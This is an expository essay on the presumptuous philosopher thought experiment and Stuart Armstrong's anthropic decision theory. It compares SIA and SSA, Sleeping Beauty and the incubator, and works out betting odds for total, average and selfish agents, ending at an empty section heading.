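# The Presumptuous Philosopher as a Bet: Stuart Armstrong's Anthropic Decision Theory

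## Bostrom's philosopher and the two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

The presumptuous philosopher is a thought experiment in anthropic reasoning, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devised it as an objection to a rule that treats your own existence as evidence that the universe holds a great many people. Because the argument over probabilities had stalled, Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher, later turned the thought experiment into a question about betting and argued that the right odds depend on what the bettor values.

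### The story and its numbers

In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) imagines that in the year 2100 physicists have used considerations of "super-duper symmetry" to narrow the candidates for a theory of everything to two, T1 and T2. These considerations favour neither theory. Both theories imply a finite cosmos, but it contains a trillion trillion observers (10²⁴) if T1 is true and a trillion trillion trillion (10³⁶) if T2 is true. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment that will refute one of the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because T2 is about a trillion times more likely than T1. He has no data that the physicists lack. He gets his figure by dividing 10³⁶ by 10²⁴, since he thinks that a cosmos with a trillion times as many observers gives him a trillion times as many chances to exist in it.

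*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) retells the story with fewer observers in the small universe, a trillion (10¹²), and the same 10³⁶ in the large one. This raises the ratio to 10²⁴ and the philosopher's odds from a trillion to one to a trillion trillion to one. The logic is the same. The figures below are Armstrong's.

### Two rules, two credences

The philosopher is applying the self-indication assumption, or SIA. In Armstrong's wording, an observer should reason as if drawn at random from all the observers who might exist, given what he knows. (Bostrom used the name more narrowly, for the boost that populous worlds receive, so Armstrong's SIA is Bostrom's SIA plus the sampling rule described below.) To apply it, start with the non-anthropic probability of each world, meaning the probability an outsider would give it without using the fact of his own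 existence. Multiply by the number of observers in that world, then rescale so that the results add up to one. Physics is indifferent here, so each universe starts at 1/2:

- small universe: 1/2 × 10¹²
- large universe: 1/2 × 10³⁶

The philosopher's credence in the large universe is therefore 10³⁶ / (10³⁶ + 10¹²), or 10²⁴ / (10²⁴ + 1). This is about one part in 10²⁴ short of certainty.

The rival rule is the self-sampling assumption, or SSA. The observer keeps the non-anthropic probability of each world, then treats himself as a random draw from the observers who actually exist in that world and belong to his reference class (the population he counts himself a sample of). Under SSA the philosopher still gives each universe a probability of 1/2. The number of observers affects only his probability of being a particular one of them, which is 1/2 × 10⁻¹² in the small universe and 1/2 × 10⁻³⁶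 in the large one. Added up over everybody in each universe, these probabilities come to 1/2 again. He should therefore let the physicists run their experiment.

The philosopher also knows that he is a presumptuous philosopher, which affects the argument. Armstrong points out that if each universe contained exactly one such person, the SIA argument would collapse. The philosopher is 10²⁴ times more likely to exist in the large universe, but an observer there is 10²⁴ times less likely to be the one philosopher, and the two factors cancel. SSA does worse with this version, since with all observers in the reference class it would make him nearly certain that the universe is *small*. The story works as intended only if philosophers are equally common per head in both universes. Armstrong takes the simplest case, with one philosopher in the small universe and N = 10²⁴ in the large one, and both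 of the credences above then stand.

### Why Bostrom counted this against SIA

Bostrom's first complaint is that nobody would believe the philosopher, and he suspects the Nobel committee would be reluctant to give the philosopher the prize. Nothing the philosopher sees would be surprising in a small universe, since some observers would exist and he would be one of them. Yet under SIA he should be almost certain, by reasoning alone, that the universe is large. Bostrom extends the argument by comparing a finite universe with an infinite one. As long as the infinite universe has a nonzero prior probability, a follower of SIA must give it probability one, which would settle an open question in cosmology without any astronomical observation.

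Bostrom also argues that SIA goes wrong by treating your own existence as something you could have discovered to be false. Nobody can find out that he himself does not exist, since he must exist to ask the question. On Bostrom's view, you are a sample from the people who exist. SIA would be correct, he argues, if a messenger had picked a name from a list of all possible people, checked whether that person existed, and reported that he did. That report would favour a universe with more people, because the messenger could have reported the opposite.

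*The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, by Bostrom and Ćirković, continues the story in a way that makes the philosopher look worse. In the year 2200, physicists are choosing between two new theories that agree about the size of the cosmos but differ by a factor of a trillion in how densely observers populate it. The physicists offer the philosopher a bet on an experiment. They will pay him $1,000 if it favours the crowded theory, and he will pay them $10,000 if it favours the sparse one. He accepts gladly and loses. Because the experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, the result only lowers his odds on the crowded theory from a trillion to one to a million to one, and he takes the same bet again. With Armstrong's N, it would take four independent results of that quality, all against him, to bring him to even odds.

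Bostrom and Ćirković call the original case "something close to a reductio". "Close to" seems right, because the philosopher's credences are consistent and he updates them correctly, so the objection rests on how outrageous his conclusion is. Someone who finds it less outrageous can accept it, as does Ken Olum, to whom Bostrom and Ćirković were replying.

### The same puzzle with one coin

Most of the argument about SIA and SSA has been over a much smaller example, the Sleeping Beauty problem. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) quotes the version that Adam Elga published in 2000. Researchers put you to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake you once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give you a drug that erases your memory of it. When you wake, how confident should you be that the coin landed heads? Elga gave a quick argument for each of two answers.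 The first is that you were already sure you would wake, so you learn nothing new by waking and your credence should stay at 1/2. The second is that over many repetitions only a third of the wakings follow heads, so your credence should be 1/3.

Bostrom's "incubator" keeps the coin and drops the sleeper. A machine tosses the coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two people in separate, identical rooms if it lands tails. (Bostrom's own coin runs the other way round; this is Armstrong's labelling.) You find yourself in one of the rooms, knowing all this. There are three people you might be, and the two rules spread your credence over them differently:

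| Who you might be | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, room 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, room 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, room 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

So heads gets 1/2 under SSA and 1/3 under SIA, and people on the two sides go by the names "halfers" and "thirders".

If tails in the incubator creates x people instead of two, credence in the one-person outcome under SIA is 1/(x + 1), as Pereira (2020) works out in *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning*. Setting x to 10²⁴ gives the presumptuous philosopher's case. Bostrom sees no relevant difference between the two cases, so he argues that anyone who rejects the philosopher's argument should not use SIA in the incubator either. This is uncomfortable for thirders, because 1/3 looks quite reasonable with two rooms and the same formula applies for every x. Halfers also face an oddity, because under SSA the credence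 is 1/2 for every x from one upwards but jumps to 1 when x is zero, which Pereira finds "a bit jarring".

If you learn that you are in room 1, you can strike out the last row of the table and rescale the rest. The thirder's probability of heads then moves from 1/3 to 1/2, which sounds right for a fair coin, and the halfer's moves from 1/2 to 2/3. Armstrong describes the debate as a conflict among three intuitions that cannot all be true: that the answer is 1/2 at the start, that it is 1/2 once you know your room (or, for Sleeping Beauty, that it is Monday), and that you should update in the ordinary way.

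The reasoning that takes the halfer to 2/3 has an alarming result when it is applied to positions in human history instead of rooms. In Pereira's example, the total number of humans who will ever live is equally likely to be 120 billion or 1,200 billion. You learn that you are the 60 billionth, and under SSA your credence in the smaller total rises to 10/11, or about 91%. This is the Doomsday argument. SIA cancels the shift exactly, because it gives the larger total a tenfold advantage at the start, so anyone who rejects SIA loses this answer to the argument.

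SSA also depends on the choice of reference class. If the class includes a large crowd of outsiders as well as the people in the incubator, the halfer's probability of heads falls from 1/2 towards 1/3, because being in the incubator is then nearly twice as likely after tails as after heads. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, still list the presumptuous philosopher as the difficulty for SIA and the reference class as the difficulty for SSA. They argue that the choice of class does not affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough, but leave the formal theory for later work.

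### Why bet, and why repetition does not help

When people disagree about a probability, an old remedy is to have them bet on it. Someone who will pay up to 70p for a coupon worth £1 if it rains is treating rain as 70% likely. If the probabilities he assigns are inconsistent, a bookmaker can sell him a set of bets that each look fair to him but together lose him money whatever happens (a "Dutch book").

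Bostrom uses bets to defend SSA. In his example, a hundred prisoners are in a hundred cells, ninety painted blue on the outside and ten painted red, and each prisoner has to guess the colour of his own cell. If they all bet on blue, ninety win, whereas if they flip coins, about fifty do. If they all hold the same credence in blue, 90% is also the only value at which a bookmaker cannot be sure of taking money from them as a group. The argument is convincing partly because there are a hundred bettors whatever happens, whereas in the incubator the number of bettors depends on what they are betting on.

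That means long-run frequencies can't settle the question. If the incubator runs a thousand times, about 500 tosses land heads and produce 500 people, and the other 500 land tails and produce 1,000. If everybody guesses heads, 500 of the 1,500 guesses are right, which is a third, but the guess is right in 500 of the 1,000 trials, which is a half. Abramowitz reports the same pair of figures for Sleeping Beauty, and *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare* (2008), by Berry Groisman, starts from the same two-to-one ratio of tails-wakings to heads-wakings. More repetitions only make both fractions more precise. The gap is much larger in the philosopher's case. If every philosopher guesses "large" in a long series of universes, half of them of each size, all but about one guess in 10²⁴ is correct, but the guess is correct in only half of the universes.

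Armstrong argues that treating probability as a degree of belief does not avoid this problem. A well-calibrated person who gives something a probability of 1/2 expects to be wrong half the time, but "half the time" could mean half of the occasions on which he makes the estimate or half of the trials.

Dutch books look more promising, and Abramowitz takes a well-known one against halfers from Christopher Hitchcock. Before she sleeps, Beauty accepts a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each waking she accepts one that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Adding a cent or so to each prize makes a halfer strictly prefer to bet. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice, so she is down about $5 either way. Abramowitz thinks this is the wrong way to assess the bets, since a sensible bettor considers the fraction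 of her wealth at stake and how that wealth will grow over many rounds. On Abramowitz's approach, she should stake a third of her money on tails at each waking, whether she plans ahead with 1/2 or reasons on waking with 1/3. Thirders who bet for growth are then safe from Dutch books, but halfers still are not.

However, all of this assumes that the same person bears both losses. Sleeping Beauty loses $10 twice because she has the same bank account on Monday and Tuesday. The two people in the incubator are strangers who each lose $10 once, so the loss is $10 if each counts only their own money and $20 if they count both.

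The philosopher is in their position, but with far more strangers. Suppose that he and every other philosopher in his universe can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the universe is large. Let £x be the most he will pay, which corresponds to odds of x to 1 − x. If he sets the price by his credence alone, he will pay up to 50p under SSA and negligibly less than £1 under SIA. But if the universe is large, some 10²⁴ others exactly like him are buying the same coupon for the same reasons, and neither rule covers whether he should care about their winnings when deciding what odds to accept.

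## Armstrong's answer: the odds follow from what the philosopher values

Armstrong sets both rules aside. In his anthropic decision theory (ADT), an agent never asks how likely he is to be one observer or another. He needs the non-anthropic probability of each world, a list of the decisions linked with his own, and a utility function, which assigns a number to how much he values each outcome. He then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, as if he controlled all the linked decisions. He still updates the probabilities on ordinary evidence, but not on the fact that he exists.

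Two decisions are linked only if they must come out the same, so decisions that merely happen to match are not linked. In Armstrong's example, Sleeping Beauty and a stranger would each pick up a twenty-pound note on the pavement. Their decisions are not linked, because the stranger would still take the note if Beauty decided to leave it. An identical copy of Beauty facing the same choice would leave it too, so those two decisions are linked. The same is true of the philosophers in the large universe. They reason the same way from the same information, so one of them cannot buy the coupon while the others refuse.

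The probabilities have to be non-anthropic because the linked decisions already account for the copies. A philosopher who took SIA's odds of N to 1 and also multiplied the winnings by N would count his copies twice and bet at N² to 1.

That leaves the utility function. In *Anthropic decision theory I*, Armstrong (2011) distinguishes four kinds of agent. Selfish agents care only about their own welfare. Selfless agents care about some state of the world, such as whether the rainforests survive, but not about anyone's welfare, including their own. Total utilitarians value the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarians value welfare per person. The calculations below treat £2 as twice as good as £1.

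### What Sleeping Beauty would want on Sunday

Suppose that Beauty is selfless and will spend any winnings on hugging sick orphans. (Armstrong notes that drowning kittens would do just as well, since the argument needs only a fixed goal.) At each waking she can pay £x for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday, before she sleeps, she can work out what she wants her later selves to do. After heads there is one purchase, which loses £x. After tails there are two, and each gains £(1 − x). Her cause can therefore expect

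½(−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive at any price below two thirds of a pound. She wants her later selves to bet on tails at up to 2 to 1. A thirder would accept the same odds, but Beauty has used only the fair coin's probability of 1/2.

For Beauty's Sunday calculation to settle what she does on Monday, Armstrong needs the principle that an agent can commit its later selves, including copies that do not exist yet, to a choice. In the 2011 version of his paper, he defends a similar principle by arguing that anyone who can foresee a change in your preferences can make money from you by trading with you before and after it. The commitment can be conditional, so Beauty can plan one response for a self who learns that it is Monday and another for a self who learns nothing.

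Unlike Sleeping Beauty, the people in Bostrom's incubator and the philosophers did not exist before their problem began, so they had no chance to plan for it. Armstrong's second principle covers them by saying that how a problem came about is irrelevant. If two situations contain the same agents with the same options, probabilities and payoffs, the agents should decide alike in both, whether they woke up in their rooms or a machine made them there. In 2011 he expected some readers to resist this, since it assumes that adding or removing a copy makes no difference. He offered an equivalent principle, that identical agents with the same goal should act as a single agent who controls them all. This is hard to object to when they do share a goal, because it is the plan they would agree on if they could meet without finding out how many of them there were. Selfish copies have no common goal, so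 their case needs a further argument.

### The price of the coupon

The philosopher's case is the same calculation with N in place of 2. If the universe is small, one philosopher pays £x and gets nothing back. If it is large, N philosophers each make £(1 − x). A total utilitarian adds these up, and he breaks even when

½(−x) + ½N(1 − x) = 0, so x = N/(N + 1).

This corresponds to odds of N to 1. With Armstrong's N of 10²⁴, the philosopher will pay £1 minus about £10⁻²⁴. This is the bet that made Bostrom's character look ridiculous, but Armstrong's philosopher makes it while agreeing with the physicists that the two universes are equally likely. A selfless philosopher who gives his winnings to a cause will pay the same price, as long as the other philosophers support the same cause and their contributions add up.

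The N in this formula counts only the philosophers who face the bet. With one philosopher in each universe, the equation becomes ½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = 0 and the price is 50p, however many other people the large universe holds. As under SIA, the story works only if there are many philosophers. The price is also 50p if the large universe has 10²⁴ philosophers but the bookmaker reaches only one of them.

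Armstrong discusses the philosopher only as a selfish agent and as a total utilitarian, but his Sleeping Beauty formulas also give a price for the average utilitarian. Suppose first that he averages over philosophers alone. In the large universe N of them gain £(1 − x) each, so the average gain is £(1 − x), and N cancels:

½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = 0, so x = 1/2.

If he averages over everybody, the price depends on who else exists. In Armstrong's story, one person in 10¹² is a philosopher in both universes. This shrinks each bet's effect on the average by the same factor of 10¹² in both, so the price is still 50p.

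A fixed number of outsiders is different. Let both universes contain the same Ω people who are not philosophers and whom he includes in his average. Buying the coupon lowers the average by x/(1 + Ω) in the small universe and raises it by N(1 − x)/(N + Ω) in the large one. Setting the expected change to zero gives odds of N(1 + Ω) to N + Ω. For N = 10²⁴:

| Outsiders in both universes (Ω) | Average utilitarian's odds on the large universe |
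|---|---|
| none | 1 to 1 |
| 999 | about 1,000 to 1 |
| 10¹² | about 10¹² to 1 |
| 10²⁴ | about 5 × 10²³ to 1 |
| far more than 10²⁴ | about 10²⁴ to 1 |

When the outsiders greatly outnumber the philosophers, the population is practically the same size in both universes. Dividing by it no longer offsets the larger number of winners, so average and total utilitarians agree. SSA likewise approaches SIA as its reference class grows. Armstrong can say that the outsiders matter because the philosopher cares about them, which is a better reason than an arbitrary choice of class. But an average utilitarian still has to decide whose welfare to include in the average, and that decision can change his odds by a factor of 10²⁴.

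Armstrong also uses these results to explain why people react so differently to the Presumptuous Philosopher and Sleeping Beauty, which Bostrom thought were alike. He suggests that readers tend to imagine the philosopher as selfish and Sleeping Beauty as caring about all her wakings, so odds of N to 1 sound absurd for him and 2 to 1 sounds reasonable for her. He may be right, but he has no evidence about what readers imagine, and the difference between 2 and 10²⁴ could by itself explain much of the reaction.

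### An experiment that favours the small universe

Now let the physicists run an experiment, and suppose that the result favours the small universe by 1,000 to 1. Starting from even odds, the large universe now has a probability of 1/1,001. The total utilitarian's equation becomes

(1,000/1,001)(−x) + (1/1,001)N(1 − x) = 0,

so he bets on the large universe at N/1,000 to 1, which is 10²¹ to 1. The average utilitarian, without the fixed outsiders, bets at 1 to 1,000 and will pay only about a tenth of a penny for the coupon. Both have accepted the physicists' result in full.

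The total utilitarian's stubbornness looks less strange if every philosopher runs his own experiment. In the large universe, about one experiment in a thousand wrongly favours the small universe, so roughly 10²¹ philosophers see that result. A total utilitarian who sees it is choosing for everyone who sees it. If they all keep betting on the large universe, roughly 10²¹ philosophers win if the universe is large, and only one loses if it is small.

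### Philosophers who are not quite alike

Real philosophers are not identical, so a theory that covered only perfect copies would have little use. Armstrong extends his theory to non-identical agents with what he calls self-confirming linkings. A linking is self-confirming if agents who all believed in it would make the decisions it describes.

The 2011 paper describes two selfless agents who serve the same cause, the second of whom dislikes trading and suffers a penalty worth 5p if she buys. Both exist if the coin lands tails, but only one exists if it lands heads, and she is equally likely to be either. At a coupon price of 60p, if the agents think their decisions are independent, the first expects to lose 10p by buying and the second 15p, so both refuse. If they think their decisions are linked, they expect to gain 10p and 5p, so both buy, and their belief in the link is true. At 66p that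 belief would be false, because the first agent would expect to gain 1p and would buy, while the second would expect to lose 4p and would refuse. The link holds up to about 63p, where the second agent's expected gain disappears.

The belief that nobody's decision is linked to anybody else's can also be self-confirming. Causal decision theorists hold this belief, because they count only what their own act brings about. A total utilitarian philosopher who was a causal decision theorist and used non-anthropic probabilities would pay only 50p, because he would ignore the other purchases. The N to 1 bet therefore depends on a disputed view about rational choice as well as on the philosopher's values. Armstrong replies that in many situations some linking is better for every agent than none. With the coupon at 60p, for instance, the linked agents above both expect a gain and the unlinked ones get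 nothing. He admits that there may not always be a linking that everyone prefers. The agents would then have to negotiate, a problem he leaves aside.

Self-confirming linkings also deal with a universe that contains both altruists and egoists. Armstrong argues that the two groups are not linked, because they would decide differently even if they all believed that they were. They differ at any price between 50p, where the egoists stop buying, and the altruists' limit just short of £1. An altruist would be glad to see the egoists win, but his decision to buy doesn't make them buy. His N is therefore the expected number of altruistic philosophers in the large universe for each one in the small universe. If half of all philosophers are altruists in both, N is unchanged. If altruism were rarer in the large universe, his odds would fall in proportion.

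### How the theory developed

Armstrong reached this position through updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that looks best before any observation and then follows it. In February 2011 he wrote on the online forum LessWrong that he had spent three weeks looking for a new theory of anthropics before realising that updateless decision theory already contained one. His philosophers were then all selfish and bet at even odds, whereas his Sleeping Beauty's copies cared about one another. The altruistic philosopher who bets at a trillion trillion to one appeared in the paper he wrote later that year and in the posts he published alongside it from 1 November. *Anthropic Decision Theory* (Armstrong, 2021) collects those posts and a later one about selfishness.

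The 2011 version of the paper gave the large universe 10²⁴ observers and the small one 10¹², a ratio of a trillion, but still had the philosopher bet at a trillion trillion to one. The 2017 revision corrects the larger figure to 10³⁶. The 2011 version also counted two decisions as linked only if the agents could *prove* that the decisions would be the same. The revision replaces that requirement with self-confirming linkings. Armstrong later described the philosopher as a gambler for high rewards and said that there no longer seemed to be any paradox.

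### How much of the paradox remains

In the paper itself he claims a little less, saying only that the altruist's bet is "no more counter-intuitive than maximising expected utility" when the payoffs are huge and the probabilities tiny. That comparison does not quite fit the original story, in which the large universe has a probability of 1/2. The individual gains in that story are oddly small. At the break-even price, the philosopher in the small universe loses almost a whole pound, and each of the 10²⁴ philosophers in the large universe gains about 10⁻²⁴ of a pound. A total utilitarian has to treat the one loss and the combined gains as equal. Someone who thinks that imperceptible benefits do not add up to a large one will refuse the bet, and needs no theory of anthropic probability to do so.

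The comparison fits better once evidence comes in. After seven results of 1,000 to 1 against the large universe, its probability is about 10⁻²¹, and the total utilitarian still bets on it at 1,000 to 1. Many people find this kind of gamble unacceptable in any context. If that is the only problem with the philosopher, Armstrong has made real progress, because the objection no longer concerns treating one's own existence as evidence.

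Armstrong's philosopher can still give the same advice as Bostrom's, who told the physicists not to bother with their experiment. Suppose the experiment costs each philosopher £1, and skipping it leads to a loss of £L if the universe is small and no loss if it is large. Running it then costs a total of £N in the large universe and saves £(L − 1) in the small one, so a total utilitarian will want the experiment only if L is greater than N + 1. With N at 10²⁴, he will tell the physicists to save their money, as Bostrom's philosopher did. His reason is different, because he doesn't claim to know the size of the universe.

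One response is to limit utility, so that no outcome is worth more than some fixed amount. If the limit applies to the winnings from the bet, a limit of £1 or more changes nothing, because the combined winnings at the break-even price come to just under £1. If it applies to everyone's total welfare, it can change the odds, because the large universe already holds far more welfare and a further pound adds less there. For a philosopher who values the logarithm of total welfare (which has no upper limit but grows ever more slowly), a pound counts for 1/N as much in a universe with N times the welfare, and he bets at 1 to 1. If there is a true upper limit and even the small universe has nearly reached it, he can bet heavily on the small universe. All of this is consistent with ADT, but he is no longer a total utilitarian in the ordinary sense.

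Infinite populations are harder to handle. If the large universe holds infinitely many philosophers and the small one holds finitely many, the total utilitarian will pay any price below £1 as long as the infinite universe has some chance of being real. This is the betting version of Bostrom's complaint that SIA gives such a universe a probability of one. If both universes are infinite, he has to weigh an infinite loss against an infinite gain, and the result is undefined. When a reader raised such cases soon after the 2011 paper, Armstrong replied that he did not know how to deal with infinite ethics and had not designed ADT for it. He is more confident in the 2017 revision, where he claims that ADT can handle infinite cases as long as utilities are bounded or the agent has only finitely many options. Bounded utilities do keep the sums finite. Having finitely many options helps less, because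 the philosopher has only two, buying and refusing, and he still cannot rank them if the difference between them is undefined.

The LessWrong commenter drnickbone points out a problem with bounds in *All of drnickbone's Comments + Replies*. A big enough universe contains so many copies of you that their welfare alone reaches the limit. If all the candidate universes are that big, the theory gives little basis for distinguishing them. In the same exchange, Armstrong agreed that ADT depends on where the bounds lie, whereas SIA's answer in finite cases does not, and he conceded that "the infinite case is not solved". He suggested that there might still be a correct decision where no probability can be computed, since an agent could not care what happens in some of the troublesome universes.

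## What should a selfish philosopher bet?

Armstrong argues that a selfish philosopher should bet at even odds, which gives the physicists no reason to object. If the universe is large, the other philosophers will buy the coupon whenever he does, but he doesn't care about their winnings. At a price of £x, he loses £x in the small universe and gains £(1 − x) in the large one. The loss and the gain are equal at 50p, so that is the most he will pay.

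Selfishness complicates the argument because selfish copies have no common goal to plan for. They describe their preferences in the same words, but each wants the money for itself.

### The principle behind even odds

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, avoided this problem by comparing a selfish Sleeping Beauty with an average utilitarian one whose average covers only her copies. After heads there is one copy, and either kind of agent loses £x by buying the coupon. After tails there are two copies, and each gains £(1 − x). The selfish agent counts only her own gain, which equals the average gain. Since the two agents' utilities match in every case, he proposed that they should make the same decision.

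In his 2017 paper, Armstrong uses a principle he calls "irrelevant inside details", under which agents should make the same decision in two situations if the setup, the possible linked decisions and the utility each agent gets from them are all the same. Since the average utilitarian pays up to 50p, the selfish agent does too.

Armstrong added the requirement about the setup later, in response to an example from Manfred, a LessWrong commenter. Manfred imagined putting the incubator's three possible people into three separate worlds, one with heads and two with tails. Each person's gains and losses are the same as before, but an average utilitarian would now pay two thirds of a pound, because the two winners no longer share a world. Requiring the worlds and the number of people in each to match excludes this example, but it also means that individual payoffs alone do not determine the answer.

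A causal decision theorist may reject the principle because it relies on linked decisions. Armstrong replies that even causal decision theorists would want other agents, including their own future copies, to follow it, so selfish agents could treat it as a deal that benefits them all. He may not need this reply for the philosopher's bet. A selfish causal decision theorist who uses non-anthropic probabilities pays 50p anyway, since the other philosophers' choices don't affect his payoff. This theorist disagrees with Armstrong only about what an average utilitarian should pay. One philosopher's purchase raises the average in the large universe by (1 − x)/N, so an average utilitarian who ignored the linked purchases would pay no more than 1/(N + 1) of a pound, rather than the same price as the selfish philosopher.

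### Who loses the bet in the small universe?

A more serious difficulty is that the calculation includes a £x loss to the philosopher in the small universe, where he may not exist. A commenter asked Armstrong about this in a 2018 LessWrong thread, *Anthropics*. With Armstrong's numbers, all but one of the 10²⁴ philosophers in the large universe have no counterpart in the small one. Yet the coupon is worth 50p to a selfish philosopher only if some version of him would exist in the small universe and buy a losing coupon.

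The commenter imagines a button that does nothing in the small universe but, in the large one, kills everyone who would not have existed if the universe had been small. No philosopher who pressed it could be confident of surviving. This shows that he can't assume he has a counterpart. It doesn't settle what he should care about, because a person can dread being killed without thinking it a misfortune that somebody identical might have existed in his place.

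The LessWrong user Beluga had raised the same problem in 2014 in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*. In Beluga's version, each of the incubator's two cells contains a gnome before the coin toss. If a person appears in the cell, the gnome adopts that person's goals and advises on the bet. Neither gnome knows which cell it is in, so each has a one in two chance of seeing a person if the coin lands heads, and is certain to see one if it lands tails. A gnome that sees a person should therefore think tails twice as likely as heads, and will advise a selfish person to pay up to two thirds of a pound. This is ordinary updating, since the gnome exists however the coin lands. With N cells, the same reasoning gives odds of N to 1 in favour of tails. Beluga recognises that this brings back the presumptuous philosopher, but doesn't consider that a strong objection.

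The gnomes give bad advice to altruists. They would tell a total utilitarian to pay 80p, when the best overall plan is to pay no more than about 67p. The mistake is to ignore the gnome in the empty cell, who, if advising an altruist, would also care about the loss next door. A commenter replying to Beluga pointed out that the right advice depends on what a gnome values if nobody appears in its cell. Beluga assumes that such a gnome values nothing, which is right only if a selfish person has no stake in a world where someone else exists instead.

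### Two kinds of selfishness

In October 2014, Armstrong accepted that the argument for two thirds was solid. He then found he could defend one half just as well, and concluded that "selfish" does not specify a single utility function. Ordinary selfishness concerns one person who continues from day to day. It gives no guidance about copies, or about worlds that contain someone exactly like you but not you.

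Armstrong's 2017 paper distinguishes two ways of filling the gap. He calls the incubator's two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are identical except for their names. After tails both exist. After heads only one does, and she is equally likely to be either. If Beauty is physically selfish, she cares about Beauty and nobody else, so a world that contains only Snow White is worth nothing to her either way. If she is psychologically selfish, she still cares only about herself when both exist, but when Snow White exists alone she counts Snow White as herself. Buying the coupon for £x then has these values for Beauty:

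| World | Probability | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |

The psychologically selfish Beauty's column is the same as the average utilitarian's, so she pays up to 50p. For the physically selfish Beauty, the expected value is ¼(−x) + ½(1 − x), or ½ − ¾x. This is half the total utilitarian's expected value of 1 − 3x/2. Halving every utility doesn't change her choice, so she pays up to two thirds of a pound, as the total utilitarian does.

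Armstrong's table stops at two people, but his definitions extend easily to N philosophers. A psychologically selfish philosopher counts the loss in the small universe as his own, whoever suffers it, and his price remains 50p. A physically selfish one has only a 1/N chance of being the philosopher who exists there. His equation is

½(1/N)(−x) + ½(1 − x) = 0, so x = N/(N + 1).

The selfish philosopher bets on the large universe at N to 1, the same odds as the total utilitarian. He takes the bet because he cares only about himself, and the loss would almost certainly fall on someone else.

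The 2017 paper still says, in its passage on the presumptuous philosopher, that a "selfish" philosopher bets at 1 to 1 and that there is no paradox. By the paper's definitions, this is true only if he is psychologically selfish. The other kind of selfish philosopher makes the bet that Bostrom found absurd. Armstrong explains the altruist's bet by adding up everyone's winnings, but he cannot explain this one that way.

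It is also odd for a philosopher who knows he exists to give weight to universes in which he doesn't. He could leave them out and update on the existence of this particular individual, but the large universe would then have a probability of N/(N + 1) and his odds would be the same. Either way, he treats his existence as something that might not have happened, which was Bostrom's complaint about SIA. Armstrong raises a related doubt, that a "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose without knowing who they are, may not extend to not knowing whether they exist.

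Of the two kinds of selfishness, the psychological kind seems to fit better with our intuitions about copies of ourselves. In 2014 Armstrong asked whether you would treat a friend differently if you learned that he was a perfect copy and that the original had never existed. Most people probably wouldn't, though how they feel about a friend may be a poor guide to how they feel about themselves.

A philosopher may also care a fraction c as much about the person who exists in his place as about himself. His odds on the large universe are then 1 to 1/N + c(1 − 1/N), or roughly 1/c to 1 unless c is minute. If he cares half as much about his replacement, he bets at about 2 to 1, and if he cares a hundredth as much, at about 100 to 1. Even slight concern for the replacement therefore greatly shortens the odds, but slight altruism towards other philosophers can lengthen them again. A psychologically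 selfish philosopher who gives each fellow philosopher's pound a trillionth of the weight of his own will bet at about a trillion to one, because there are 10²⁴ fellow philosophers.

### When only one philosopher can bet

The two kinds of egoist also bet differently if the bookmaker approaches just one philosopher in each universe, chosen at random. The total utilitarian's price then drops to 50p, and a physically selfish philosopher pays the same, because his 1/N chance of existing in the small universe cancels against his 1/N chance of being chosen in the large one.

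The psychologically selfish philosopher is certain to be the bettor if the universe is small, but has only a 1/N chance if it is large:

½(−x) + ½(1/N)(1 − x) = 0, so x = 1/(N + 1).

He therefore bets at N to 1 that the universe is *small*. Armstrong saw in February 2011 that a selfish agent would favor the small universe when only one copy could bet, though he gave no formula. SSA also recommends this bet, since an offer that would reach only one of the 10²⁴ philosophers in a large universe is strong evidence for a universe with only one philosopher.

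These are the odds he would choose as a policy, before he knows whether the bookmaker will pick him. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, exposed a problem with them when he asked Armstrong what a selfish person in the incubator should pay for a ticket that wins on heads, once she learns that she is in room 1. Armstrong answered that, before learning her room, she would want to commit to paying up to two thirds of the prize, because after tails she has an even chance of being in room 2 and paying nothing. Once she knows that she is in room 1, she can no longer escape the loss, so she wants to pay only half. She must either keep a commitment she now dislikes or let a trader profit from her change of mind. The philosopher whom the bookmaker picks has the same problem, because his odds on the small universe are N to 1 beforehand and even afterwards. A physically selfish agent avoids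 it, since her price is half the prize both before and after she learns her room.

Wei Dai also worried that a selfish agent of Armstrong's kind would stop learning from ordinary evidence. Suppose someone tosses a coin out of sight, tells 99 people the true result and tells one person the opposite. If you hear "heads", you should pay up to 99 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads. But if you average only over people who heard what you heard, a ticket priced at x dollars gains you 1 − x if the coin landed heads and loses you x if it landed tails, so you pay only up to 50 cents. Armstrong's preliminary reply was that you must account for being much more likely to hear "heads" when it is true. The break-even price then satisfies 0.99(1 − x) − 0.01x = 0, which gives 99 cents. The physically selfish agent can then ask why his chance of hearing a message should count when his chance of existing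 does not.

### Manfred's candy bars

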